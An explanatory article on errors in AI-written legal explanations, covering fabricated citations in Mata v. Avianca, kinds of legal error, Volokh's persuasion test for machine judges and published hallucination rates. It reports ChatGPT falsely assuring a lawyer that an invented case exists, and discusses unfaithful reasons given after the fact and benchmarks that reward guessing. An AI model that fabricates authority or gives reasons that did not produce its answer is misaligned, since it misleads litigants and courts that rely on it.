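# AI-Generated Legal Explanations in Courts and Legal Advice: Errors, Accountability and Assurance

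## What an AI legal explanation is and how it can go wrong

An AI legal explanation is a text, written by an AI system, that gives reasons for a legal decision or for a view of what the law requires. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write them on request, and so do the research and drafting tools that legal publishers sell to law firms. Judges, lawyers and people with no legal training read them. Many are correct, but a wrong one usually has the same layout, tone and kind of references as a correct one. Even careful readers will therefore often miss the error if they check only the text itself.

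### Three tasks and their readers

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) describes AI systems that summarise judgments, draft reasoning for judges and answer legal questions from the public. These tasks differ in who reads the output and who could notice a mistake.

An AI explanation is easiest to check when it explains a decision already made, because the reader can compare it with the judgment. A lawyer may want a summary of a judgment for a client, for example, and a self-represented litigant (a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer) may ask a chatbot why they lost. Checking is harder for people who need the explanation because they find the judgment difficult to read.

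Judges and their law clerks draft reasons for a decision that is about to be made, so there is no finished judgment to check the draft against. Only the judge, or a clerk who reads the draft first, can catch an error before it takes effect. The parties see the reasons only once they are a court's ruling, and the loser then has to appeal or ask the judge to withdraw them.

The remaining task is advising how the law applies to someone's facts, such as whether a debt is too old to sue on. Lawyers use AI for this and can check the answer. If they don't, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to check it, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?*. Self-represented litigants rarely have the skills to verify what a chatbot tells them, and the chatbot may be the only help they get, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)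 Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone that they have no case and they give up, no opponent or judge reads the advice.

### Authorities, holdings and citations

Lawyers support a legal claim with an authority: a statute, a rule or an earlier court decision. In England and the United States, a higher court's decision generally binds the courts below it, but only on the point of law that the court decided, called the holding. Other remarks in the judgment may persuade a later court without binding it.

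A dispute about an old credit card debt shows the difference a holding can make. Under section 5 of the *Limitation Act 1980*, a creditor has six years to sue on an ordinary contract from the date the "cause of action accrued", which is when the creditor first had every fact it needed to prove its claim. A borrower named Doyle last paid around April 2009. The lender then served a default notice, a formal warning that gave him until December 2009 to make up the missed payments. The claim for the whole balance came in October 2015, which was in time only if the six years ran from the deadline rather than the last payment. According to the housing charity Shelter's summary of *Doyle v PRA Group (UK) Ltd*, the Court of Appeal held in 2019 that time ran from the deadline, because the lender had no right to demand the full balance without a default notice.

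A citation is the reference that lets a reader find an authority. The citation for Doyle's case, [2019] EWCA Civ 12, refers to the twelfth judgment of 2019 from the civil division of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. American citations often give a volume and page instead, so 925 F.3d 1339 means page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. A pincite adds the exact page or paragraph. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) separates substantive citations, which directly support a legal claim, from procedural and secondary ones. Errors in substantive citations matter most because they change the meaning of the argument.

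### How a language model writes about law

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. In its guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that the result is the most likely combination of words, not necessarily the most accurate answer. Citations follow a regular format, so a model can produce a correctly formatted one whether or not the case exists. The judiciary also warns that chatbots often rely on American and historic law, even when the question concerns England.

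In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a document collection and then writes its answer from what it found. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes the basic version in three steps. First, before any question arrives, the system splits its documents into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the passage's content. Second, it converts the user's question into a vector too, scores its similarity to every stored passage and picks the closest few. Third, it adds those passages to the prompt the model answers from.

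*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test built on Canadian case law, calls retrieval a natural fit for legal questions because legal answers should rest on authorities that a reader can inspect. But a document's similarity to a question is a poor guide to its legal force. For example, a 2018 advice page on old credit card debts could closely match a question and still predate the ruling in Doyle's case. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) says that earlier systems invented citations outright, whereas systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete.

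Polished, confident prose is not evidence of accuracy under either design. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi and European data protection law and found that they gave their fabricated citations an average confidence of 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.95 for correct answers. That difference is too small to warn a reader. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says one sign that a litigant may have used AI is content that is persuasive and well written but contains obvious errors on closer inspection.

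### *Mata v. Avianca*

The problem became widely known in 2023 through a dispute over a time limit for suing. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then asked for supporting cases, which the chatbot generated. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing after checking it for "flow" but without reading any of the decisions it cited.

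In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers could not find most of the cases that the plaintiff's lawyers had cited. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York examined the fake cases in its sanctions opinion. The citation for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, belonged to an unrelated case, and its text relied on real but irrelevant decisions, including one about penalties for lawyers' misconduct. Schwartz, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. When he asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist". The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. It found bad faith largely because they stood by the cases after the judge had questioned them. Liu and colleagues have since counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

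### Four faults in one debt claim

An AI legal explanation can invent an authority, misstate a real one, draw a wrong inference from real sources, leave out a source, or give reasons that did not produce the answer. People often call such false content "hallucination", but they define the term differently. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary includes fictitious cases, misleading information about the law and factual mistakes. Liu and colleagues measured how often models hallucinate by counting only citations that matched no real case or carried the wrong case's name, and they describe their figure as a lower bound.

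An invented example from England shows how differently the faults appear to a reader. Ms Reed missed a credit card payment in January 2019 and then stopped paying. The lender served a default notice, which expired on 10 June 2019. She paid £20 on 3 March 2025. On 1 September 2025 the lender issued a claim for the full balance, and Ms Reed, who has no lawyer, asks a chatbot whether it came too late. A correct answer might run:

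1. A lender must sue on a simple contract within six years of the date on which its cause of action accrued (*Limitation Act 1980*, section 5).
2. For the full balance of a regulated credit card debt, time runs from the expiry of the default notice (*Doyle v PRA Group (UK) Ltd* [2019] EWCA Civ 12), which here was 10 June 2019.
3. A part payment made before the six years are up starts them afresh (*Limitation Act 1980, Part II*, section 29).
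4. Ms Reed paid £20 on 3 March 2025, while time was still running.
5. The lender issued its claim on 1 September 2025, so the claim is in time.

Those five sentences hold about a dozen separate claims, and a reader has to check them in different places.

| Sentence | Claims inside it | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Section 5 exists; it sets six years; they run from accrual | The Act |
| 2 | The case exists under that number; the court held what the sentence reports; the lender wants the full balance of a regulated agreement; the notice expired on 10 June 2019 | A case database; the judgment; the claim form and credit agreement; the notice |
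| 3 | A part payment restarts time, but only if time has not yet run out | The Act |
| 4 | Ms Reed paid on that date; six years had not passed | Her bank statement; arithmetic |
| 5 | The lender sued on that date; the conclusion follows | The claim form; the reader's own reasoning |

**Fabricated authority.** Suppose the fourth sentence instead says that the £20 does not count, because a payment made under threat of court action never restarts time, and cites *Harlow Finance Ltd v Dent*. The answer changes to "out of time". No such case exists (the name is made up for this example), and a few minutes' search of a free case database should show that it is missing. The reader still has to treat the missing case as a warning, whereas Schwartz told himself that *Varghese* might be unpublished or hard to access. The reader must also check the case name as well as the citation number, since a fabricated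 citation can lead to a different case. Invented statute citations are easier to catch. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of legal AI errors, gives the example of a citation to article 1300 of a civil code with only 1,260 articles. Fabricated authority also includes invented quotations from real cases, which a reader has to check by searching the judgment for the words.

**Misstated authority.** The explanation could instead include the fourth sentence but, in the second, wrongly cite *Doyle* for the rule that time runs from the first missed payment. On that rule, the six years ended in January 2025. Under section 29(7), a later payment cannot revive a claim that is already barred, so Ms Reed's £20 in March came too late to help the lender, and the answer is again "out of time". Looking up the citation will not expose the error, because the case is real, comes from the right court and concerns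 this question. The false rule also resembles the argument that Doyle's side made, which the county court accepted before the Court of Appeal overturned its decision. To find the error, a reader has to read what the Court of Appeal decided, or find a later judgment that restates it, such as the same court's *Goodinson v PRA Group (UK) Ltd* (2021), at paragraph 8.

The false rule is also close to a true one. When a lender sues only for the missed instalments, the limitation period does run from the dates they fell due, according to the advisers' website AskCPAG. Misstatements are often this close to the correct law. In the Saudi part of its test, *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* found that 40% of the wrong citations on answerable questions were within three articles of the right one.

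**Wrong inference or omission.** An explanation can cite real sources and describe them accurately but still reach the wrong conclusion. This would happen if the fifth sentence of the original example concluded that time restarted for only £20 of the debt because Ms Reed paid only £20. Under section 29(5), a payment towards a debt restarts time for the whole debt. A reader can find this error only by checking the reasoning against the section. *LexAgentHallu* records a related error, in which a model treats a local regulation as overriding a higher-ranking statute.

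An omission is harder to find. If the explanation left out its third and fourth sentences and the fifth concluded that the six years ended in June 2025, it would be short, well sourced and wrong, and checking its citations would not reveal the error. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that reviewing the output cannot catch such errors even in principle, because nothing in it points to what is absent, so the reader has to redo the work. That is slightly too strong, since an experienced debt adviser would ask at once whether Ms Reed had paid anything. But the adviser would ask because of knowledge from outside the text, which the people in this case may lack. Ms Reed does not know that her £20 payment matters, and a judge, who would understand its importance, does not know that she made it. The lender knows both, and will raise the payment after she has spent months on a hopeless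 defence and risked an order for costs, which Shelter warns can follow a failed defence of this kind.

Human lawyers leave things out too. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI surveys of state statutes with a compilation by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Many of the provisions that looked like AI errors were real ones that the lawyers had missed.

**Unfaithful reasons.** Finally, an explanation can be correct but unfaithful, meaning that its stated reasons are not those that produced the answer. In the original five sentences, each claim is true and the conclusion follows, but the system may still have arrived at "in time" by another route, perhaps from a hint in the wording of the question, and then generated legal reasons to match. The conclusion can easily come first, as it did when Schwartz's opening request told ChatGPT to argue that the clock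 had stopped, before any authority had been cited.

Ms Reed could not find this fault by checking statutes or judgments. She would have to take the £20 payment out of the facts and ask the system again. Without the payment the claim is late, so if the system still answers "in time", the payment probably did not produce the original answer. She might reasonably not care, since the answer was right, but a judge should, because a court owes the parties the reasons on which its decision rests. A system that decides debt cases on an irrelevant cue will also eventually get one wrong.

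### Verification and assurance

Verification means checking each claim in a single explanation against the source it cites, and the right-hand column of the table is a rough plan for doing so. If Ms Reed verifies her five sentences, she learns whether she can rely on them. Assurance is evidence, open to outside scrutiny, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A court service considering offering the same chatbot to every debtor in the country needs to know how often it omits the part-payment rule, how much harm follows, and how likely anyone is to catch the mistake in time.

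Williams takes those three quantities from risk analysis and argues that no body of evidence covers them all for legal AI. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at a single point in time, but not how serious the failures are or whether people notice them. Official approval does not provide this evidence either. In the New York courts, a technology division approves the AI tools that judges and staff may use, but its approval means that a product is technologically safe and does not establish whether it is suitable for any particular legal task.

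## Arguments about whether a persuasive legal explanation is enough

A court could decide whether to trust an AI system by asking experienced lawyers if its explanations convince them. Volokh (2019) argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that courts should in principle accept a machine as a judge if expert readers find its opinions at least as persuasive as those of ordinary human judges. Whether he is right depends on what people need legal reasons for and how often wrong explanations convince readers.

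### What legal reasons are for

People can tell from a court's reasons how courts will treat the next case. Schauer (2009) points out in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they would do the same whenever rain is forecast. In Doyle's case, the Court of Appeal reasoned that a lender has no right to the full balance without a default notice, and that reason applies to other borrowers too.

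A court that gives a reason therefore commits itself, at least presumptively, to following that reason in later cases. Schauer's example of a commitment that failed is *Shelley v. Kraemer*, in which the US Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing property agreements that excluded people by race. Its stated reason was that private discrimination becomes an act of the state once a court enforces it. That reason would also have covered racist wills and the eviction of trespassers for racist motives, but the Court was unwilling to apply it to those cases.

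The losing party needs reasons to appeal, since a higher court can hardly correct a mistake it cannot see. American courts apply the same thinking to government agencies. In *Flav-O-Rich Inc v. National Labor Relations Board*, an appeals court declined to enforce the labour board's orders as they stood, and noted that the board must state its reasons when it refuses to reopen a case.

Writing reasons may also restrain the person who decides. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the usual expectation that judges who have to write down their reasons, and answer for them, will think harder and keep closer to the law. Judges talk of rulings that "will not write" when they favoured a result but could find no respectable legal argument for it.

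Finally, reasons show respect to the person who lost. Kochan (2026) quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's view that unreasoned authority treats a person as "a mere object of the law". Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, derives the duty to give reasons from the way people take part in a court case. Voters take part in an election by voting, and nobody expects the result to be rational. But the parties to a lawsuit present evidence and reasoned arguments, so the hearing becomes "a farce" if the decision makes no pretence of being rational. It seems to follow that a judge's reasons should respond to the parties' arguments, and that convincing an outsider is not enough.

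Courts often decide without giving reasons. Juries give none for their verdicts. In its 2006 term, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review and decided 73 cases with full opinions, and it typically refuses the other requests in one sentence. Cohen (2009), in *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons*, asks whether the rule of law requires reasons. But people who accept an unexplained ruling trust something else, such as the judge's character or the fact that twelve jurors heard the evidence. Volokh concedes that a machine has no personal standing of this sort, so only its written reasons could make anyone accept its decisions.

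### The case for the persuasion test

Volokh calls his proposal the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human judges would each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of retired judges would then read the opinions without knowing who wrote which, and report which ones persuaded them. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average human, and wouldn't need to be perfect, since the judges it would replace aren't.

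Volokh would judge a machine's opinions by whether they persuade rather than whether they are correct, because lawyers disagree about what is correct and one lawyer may think several answers defensible. Many disputes have no agreed answer to check an opinion against, but readers can still say whether it led them to agree with its result. That is a stricter standard than admiring how well it was argued. Readers who agree with a machine's results in case after case believe that it is getting the law right, and would struggle to explain why it is nevertheless a bad judge.

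He also answers the worry that a skilful writer could manipulate the panel. Retired judges have spent decades listening to professional persuaders, and should be good at discarding improper appeals to emotion. Any method of choosing human judges relies on fallible evaluators too. Human judges also have prejudices that a machine might avoid, such as favouring attractive people or lawyers who are their friends.

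Volokh would require more than one successful test before letting an AI system decide cases. The system would first draft opinions for a judge to review, as a staff attorney does, and businesses could agree to try it in arbitration (private dispute resolution). It would decide cases alone only if judges almost never had to revise its drafts, much as a law firm stops checking every document once it promotes an associate to partner. In the United States, this would generally need a constitutional amendment. People who can't afford long litigation could benefit greatly, since a machine could quickly give full reasons where a busy judge now issues a one-line ruling.

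For each possible result *r*, the system writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M(r)*. It then predicts how persuasive each opinion will be, *P(M(r))*, and issues the one with the highest score. This procedure favours the right result only to the extent that the right result is easier to argue. It could pick the wrong result in the case of Ms Reed, the invented debtor whose £20 payment restarted the six years. An opinion in her favour could cite the non-existent *Harlow Finance Ltd v Dent* as a case exactly on point, and could easily outscore an honest opinion for the lender.

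### Objections to machine judges

Some critics would reject a machine judge even if its opinions were excellent. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen argue that judging means following rules, and that a machine with no human life behind it and no commitment to the rules cannot follow them. Volokh replies by imagining two machines, Judge Hal, which works from programmed legal rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against binding precedents. If the panel found Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would choose Robby.

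Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to this focus on output. Even if a system accurately predicted how a good judge would rule, its prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. A litigant who only wants the right result may not care. The objection is stronger in unusual cases, where a pattern that matched past good rulings may no longer match good rulings. A panel that had read only ordinary cases would have had no warning of this.

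Frank Pasquale's *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) accepts computers as assistants to human decision-makers but, as Volokh reports, opposes using them as replacements. The two therefore disagree about promoting an assistant to decision-maker. Volokh thinks an assistant has earned that promotion if judges nearly always adopt its drafts. But it earned that record while judges were still reading the drafts and catching the occasional bad one, which nobody would do after the promotion. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that persuasive, human-like text encourages professionals to defer to it. The adoption rate may therefore also overstate the quality of the drafts, since a judge who has stopped reading closely will adopt almost all of them.

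Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI adjudication to make the legal system as a whole harder to understand, more dependent on data, more alienating and more disillusioning. They think dividing the work between people and machines creates its own difficulties, and they put most hope in a larger role for government in shaping the market for AI justice. Volokh quotes two further doubts from a draft of their article: programmers may be unable to make a machine depart from a rule when applying it strictly would be unjust, and an AI judge's explanation might not describe what its algorithm did. A panel could notice an unjust result in a case it read, but not a loss of public faith in the courts, which would show up only after years of machine rulings.

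Readers could also lose faith in honest opinions. *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (Re, 2024) predicts an arms race in which judges use AI-enhanced rhetoric to bolster their legitimacy and the public grows more cynical to avoid being fooled. Persuasive writing would then be a weaker sign of an opinion's quality than it is now.

Kieffaber (2026), by contrast, argues in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that textualists, who decide cases by the ordinary meaning of the enacted words, should welcome machine judges. Kieffaber imagines a republic where a system called "Judge.AI" rules on disputes and gives advisory opinions beforehand. If the advice were reliable, people could learn their legal position before they acted, which would serve the guiding purpose of legal reasons better than waiting for someone to sue.

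### How much a reader's conviction proves

Suppose that 85% of a system's explanations are correct. Suppose also that 90% of the correct ones convince their readers, and so do 80% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented, but they show what a reader can learn from being convinced. Out of 1,000 explanations:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinces the reader | 765 | 120 | 885 |
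| Fails to convince | 85 | 30 | 115 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Of the 885 convincing explanations, 765 are correct. That is about 86%, barely more than the 85% a reader could have assumed without reading them. Bayes' rule, which is used to update probabilities with new evidence, multiplies the odds of correctness by the ratio of the rates at which correct and wrong explanations convince people. That ratio is 90 to 80, so the odds rise from about 5.7 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1. Better writing doesn't necessarily help. If 99% of correct explanations and 98% of wrong ones convinced people, a convincing explanation would have only about an 85% chance of being correct.

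By the same arithmetic, a machine can convince readers more often than a human judge does while also being wrong more often. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time. The judge's correct opinions convince readers 90% of the time, but the wrong ones do so only half the time because weak reasoning shows in the writing. The judge then convinces readers 880 times in 1,000. The machine does so 885 times, so it narrowly passes Volokh's test despite making three times as many mistakes.

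Volokh could reply that these calculations assume there is a correct answer, and that hard cases have none. That is a good reply where experts would still disagree after reading every source, and agreement among trusted readers may be the best measure available there. But it does not apply to matters of fact, such as whether a case exists or whether a judgment contains a quoted sentence, and Volokh himself drops the persuasion standard for facts. He would test a machine that decides which witnesses to believe on cases where the organisers already know the truth, perhaps from evidence that surfaced later, and score it on whether it finds that truth. Citations could be tested the same way.

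A larger panel helps less than one might hope, because people reading the same text do not err independently. Ten retired judges who read an explanation of Ms Reed's case that omitted her £20 payment would all be missing the same fact. If ten readers did judge independently and an explanation convinced all ten, its chance of being correct would rise to about 95%, although only about a third of correct explanations would convince all ten.

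An opponent who challenges the explanation can supply that fact, as the lender would here. Suppose that after hearing the challenge, readers still accept 80% of the correct explanations but only 20% of the wrong ones. They then accept 680 correct explanations and 30 wrong ones, so an accepted explanation now has a 96% chance of being correct. But they also reject 170 correct explanations, up from 85.

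This is close to Fuller's account of a trial, in which each side may present proofs and arguments. Volokh's simplest design partly resembles it too, since the judge reads an AI-written opinion for every possible result before choosing one. But a single system would write all the opinions and could omit the same authority from each, whereas a real opponent has separate sources and a stake in the outcome. The protection is also uneven, because a lender's lawyers can challenge an explanation that favours Ms Reed much better than she can challenge one that favours the lender.

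Persuasion would also be better evidence if readers opened the cited sources before deciding. Organisers could slip explanations with known errors into the test and count how many convinced the panel. Volokh's version doesn't measure that rate, and without it nobody can tell how reliable the panel's approval is.

### The realist reply

Defenders of machine judges can answer that human judges also decide first and find their reasons later. The American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote of the judicial "hunch", an initial sense of how a case should come out. As Schauer tells it, Hutcheson and the lawyer Jerome Frank believed that this hunch came less from statutes and precedents than from things the law officially ignores. For Frank, these included the judge's politics, personality and feelings about the people in court. Karl Llewellyn, another of these "legal realists", thought judges often did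 follow general rules, but rarely the ones in law books. For example, a judge might follow a rule that mining companies should win.

The realists also claimed that a judge with a hunch can nearly always find law to support it. Llewellyn argued this by pairing accepted maxims for reading statutes that conflict with each other. For example, one maxim is that judges should ignore the legislative history when the words are clear, and another is that they should not apply clear words literally if the result would depart from what the legislature intended. He was writing about appeals, where both sides usually have a decent argument, not about the many cases in which the law is plain. Later research attributes a larger role to the law in lower courts than the more extreme realists did.

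Volokh argues that human judges, like other people, often cannot say with confidence why they reached a judgment, and instead offer explanations that they hope will persuade. He therefore requires an AI judge to give reasons that support its result, but not a true account of how it reached that result.

Reasons of that kind can still be useful. Schauer credits the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom with separating how a judge reaches a decision from how the judge justifies it. Suppose a judge dislikes an evasive debtor and rules for the lender, then writes that under *Doyle* the limitation period ran only from the expiry of the default notice. An appeal court can check that reasoning against the statute and *Doyle* without knowing about the dislike, and lawyers can use it to advise later clients. The reasoning may also constrain the judge in later cases. If another lender sues for a full balance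 without having served a default notice, the same reasoning defeats the claim, however much the judge prefers lenders.

The argument that writing reasons restrains judges is weaker, because it depends on some results being impossible to justify in writing. If Llewellyn was right about hard cases, few are. Whether an after-the-fact reason shows the loser respect depends on how much candour a judge owes. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, reports David Shapiro's narrow definition, under which judges lack candour only when they write something they do not believe. A judge who started from a hunch can meet that standard by sincerely believing that the reasons justify the result. Fallon also cites a stricter view, that judges should not conceal their motives, and the judge who disliked the debtor does not meet that standard.

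### Whether a machine's reasons can bind

Appellate review can be applied fairly well to a machine's decisions, because a higher court can test the stated reasons against the law whoever or whatever wrote them, though it will miss an omission that neither party notices. The requirement of candour can't be applied in the same way, because even Shapiro's narrow definition requires someone who believes the reasons. Volokh accepts that an AI judge can be neither sincere nor insincere. He treats a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to good results, and would give them up for better ones.

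Commitment is the harder problem, because a court's reasons guide people only if the court follows them in later cases. The researcher Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial language models 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts, in more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School's account of the work, Chen found that a model could answer the same question differently a few months later. An irrelevant remark about the best colour in the world affected whether a model classed a tomato as a vegetable. Kieffaber's advisory opinions would be of little use if they came from a system this inconsistent.

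The legal scholar Eric Posner reports more encouraging results in a 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In his experiment on choosing which jurisdiction's law governs a case, AI models applied the rules with complete consistency, while human judges disagreed and sometimes made mistakes. This is compatible with Chen's finding, because Posner's models had definite rules to apply, whereas Chen's had to judge what ordinary words mean. Models may therefore be consistent when the rules already settle the answer but inconsistent in borderline cases, where people most need to be able to rely on an earlier ruling.

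Posner himself does not want machines to replace judges, partly because it is unclear whether the reasons a machine gives are the ones that produced its decision. He adds that models learn from published opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story" of law and omit the real motives and pressures behind decisions. As a result, models could follow the law more closely than people do. In another of his experiments, a defendant's sympathetic qualities had some influence on human judges but none on the models. Models could also lack the practical judgment that the official story conceals. Posner notes that law students also apply rules rigidly, and that few people would want them as judges.

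A court could supply the missing commitment from outside the model by publishing the system's rulings and screening each new draft against them, much as Judge Robby screens opinions against precedent. That would at least expose contradictions, although someone would have to decide whether two cases were alike. Alternatively, a human judge could read the draft, adopt its reasons and answer for them in later cases. The commitment would then be the judge's own, but it would be only as good as the judge's reading of the draft, and the judge would have to stay in the role that Volokh's promotion step removes.

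## Tests of how often AI legal explanations are wrong

A judge deciding whether to trust an AI draft needs to know roughly how often such drafts are wrong. Published error rates range from zero to 88%, because researchers have given models very different tasks and counted different things as errors.

### The first error rates

Dahl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked general chatbots specific questions about federal court cases. The chatbots' hallucination rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 (reported in Lou and Shin 2026, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*). If a question had an answer on record, such as which judge wrote an opinion, they checked the chatbot's answer against the record. For questions about holdings, they had no answer key, so they counted a hallucination when two model outputs contradicted each other. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in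 *Hallucination-Free?*, tested retrieval-based research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries (also reported in Demir 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*).

Both ranges describe older software. OpenAI has moved from GPT-4 to GPT-6, Llama 2 is just as dated, and both publishers have updated their tools. The two studies asked different questions, so the gap between the ranges doesn't show how much retrieval helps. The early figures for holdings may be too low, because two outputs can agree and both be wrong. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of those answers by hand in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and could confirm only 42 as correct.

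### Fabricated citations in eight ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default model for free ChatGPT users. The prompts asked for legal documents like the real filings in which courts had found fabricated citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American opinions.

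The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about a quarter of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, but rose to 6.57%, more than five times as high, for GPT-5.1. A difference that large would be very unlikely if the two models fabricated citations at the same rate (p = 0.001).

The experiment undercuts the common assumption that each new model will fabricate less than the one before. But it tested only eight models from one company, so it can't establish that fabrication is now rising in general. Its prompts also imitated filings that had already gone wrong, so the rates may be higher than for ordinary requests. The reason for the rise is unclear. Newer models cite more obscure cases than GPT-3.5 did, which could make mistakes more likely, but the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and included the model with the lowest fabrication rate.

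These rates are a lower bound on citation errors, because Liu and colleagues counted only missing cases and mismatched names. One model output, for example, cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* as 995 F.2d 348, which is the citation for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A citation passed if the case was real and its name and number matched, even if the model misdescribed the case. An explanation that cited *Doyle* for the rule that time runs from the first missed payment would have passed, and so would an invented quotation from a real judgment.

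The rate per citation also doesn't show that readers have more checking to do, because newer models put more citations in each document. Suppose an older model writes a brief with four citations and fabricates 25% of them, while a newer one writes a brief with fifteen and fabricates 6.57% (the citation counts are invented). On average, each brief contains about one fabricated citation, but the reader of the newer brief has to look through fifteen citations to find it instead of four.

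Each of those checks may also take longer, because GPT-4o cited less familiar cases than GPT-3.5. Later opinions had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 document more than 500 times, so a judge could often recognise it. The typical case in a GPT-4o document had as few as 105 citations. A judge who has never heard of a case cannot tell from its name whether it is obscure or invented, and free databases are more likely to lack obscure cases. Liu and colleagues add that cheaper drafting will probably lead people to file more documents, so courts could have more to check even if the fabrication rate fell.

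### Searching statutes and public records

Missing a statute can do as much damage as inventing one, but counts of fabricated citations don't include missed statutes. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes several tests of large legal searches, some of them on newer models. Ho also co-wrote *Hallucination-Free?*.

In one test, researchers asked AI tools to list every federal crime in the United States Code. Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Survey, which compiles laws on a topic, found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and listed 121 that do not exist. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked the Westlaw tool to compare several states' open meetings laws, which require public bodies to deliberate in public. For Pennsylvania it analysed a law on funding municipal pensions, for Texas it drew on the election code, and for Tennessee it gave no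 answer, although the state has an Open Meetings Act. Given the same task, Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, found the right law for all three states, though it missed Tennessee's penalties. It was substantially more complete and accurate than Westlaw's tool on at least seven of ten states.

That comparison used a single query, and Ho and Martin graded the answers themselves, so it gives no error rate for either product. It does show that a legal publisher's label is no reason to expect fewer mistakes. Better comparisons would need the publishers' help, but both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have opted out of other efforts to benchmark their tools against competitors.

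Claude Fable 5 left a less visible gap in another task. Ho and Martin asked it whether a federal agency had answered the public's objections when withdrawing its environmental regulations. The model works as an agent, meaning it can search, download files and revise its plan without further instructions. In 18 minutes it found the record containing 88,800 comments, parsed more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a memorandum with precise citations. But it opened only the top ten results of each search, so it could have missed an objection that only one group raised.

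Judges' own searches also miss things. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer included a 43-page appendix listing federal officials whom the president could remove only for cause. STARA, a system from Stanford's RegLab for surveying statutes, recovered 93% of his list in less than an hour. It also found at least eight more officials who plausibly met his criteria, including one whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later.

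### When no authority fits

Demir tested whether models would say so when no authority supports a legal point. He used CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test built from American court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets saying what the cited case held. CaseHOLD removes the note and asks which of five holdings belongs there. Demir gave each question a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer.

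All six general-purpose models often chose a holding anyway. Demir compared them with "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, was the most cautious of these.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
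| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.2% on the ordinary version of the test, which always includes the right holding. A lawyer who saw only that score would have little warning of how the model behaves when the right holding is absent. By Demir's figures, nearly two-thirds of Gemini's wrong citations in the altered test came from questions where it should have chosen "none", although fewer than a third of the questions were of that kind.

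Demir uses Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models guess. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of doubt, guessing can only help. Developers who train and compare models on such tests therefore reward guessing. For a lawyer, a wrong citation is much worse than an unnecessary "none", because it can lead to sanctions, while the "none" only means spending time looking something up.

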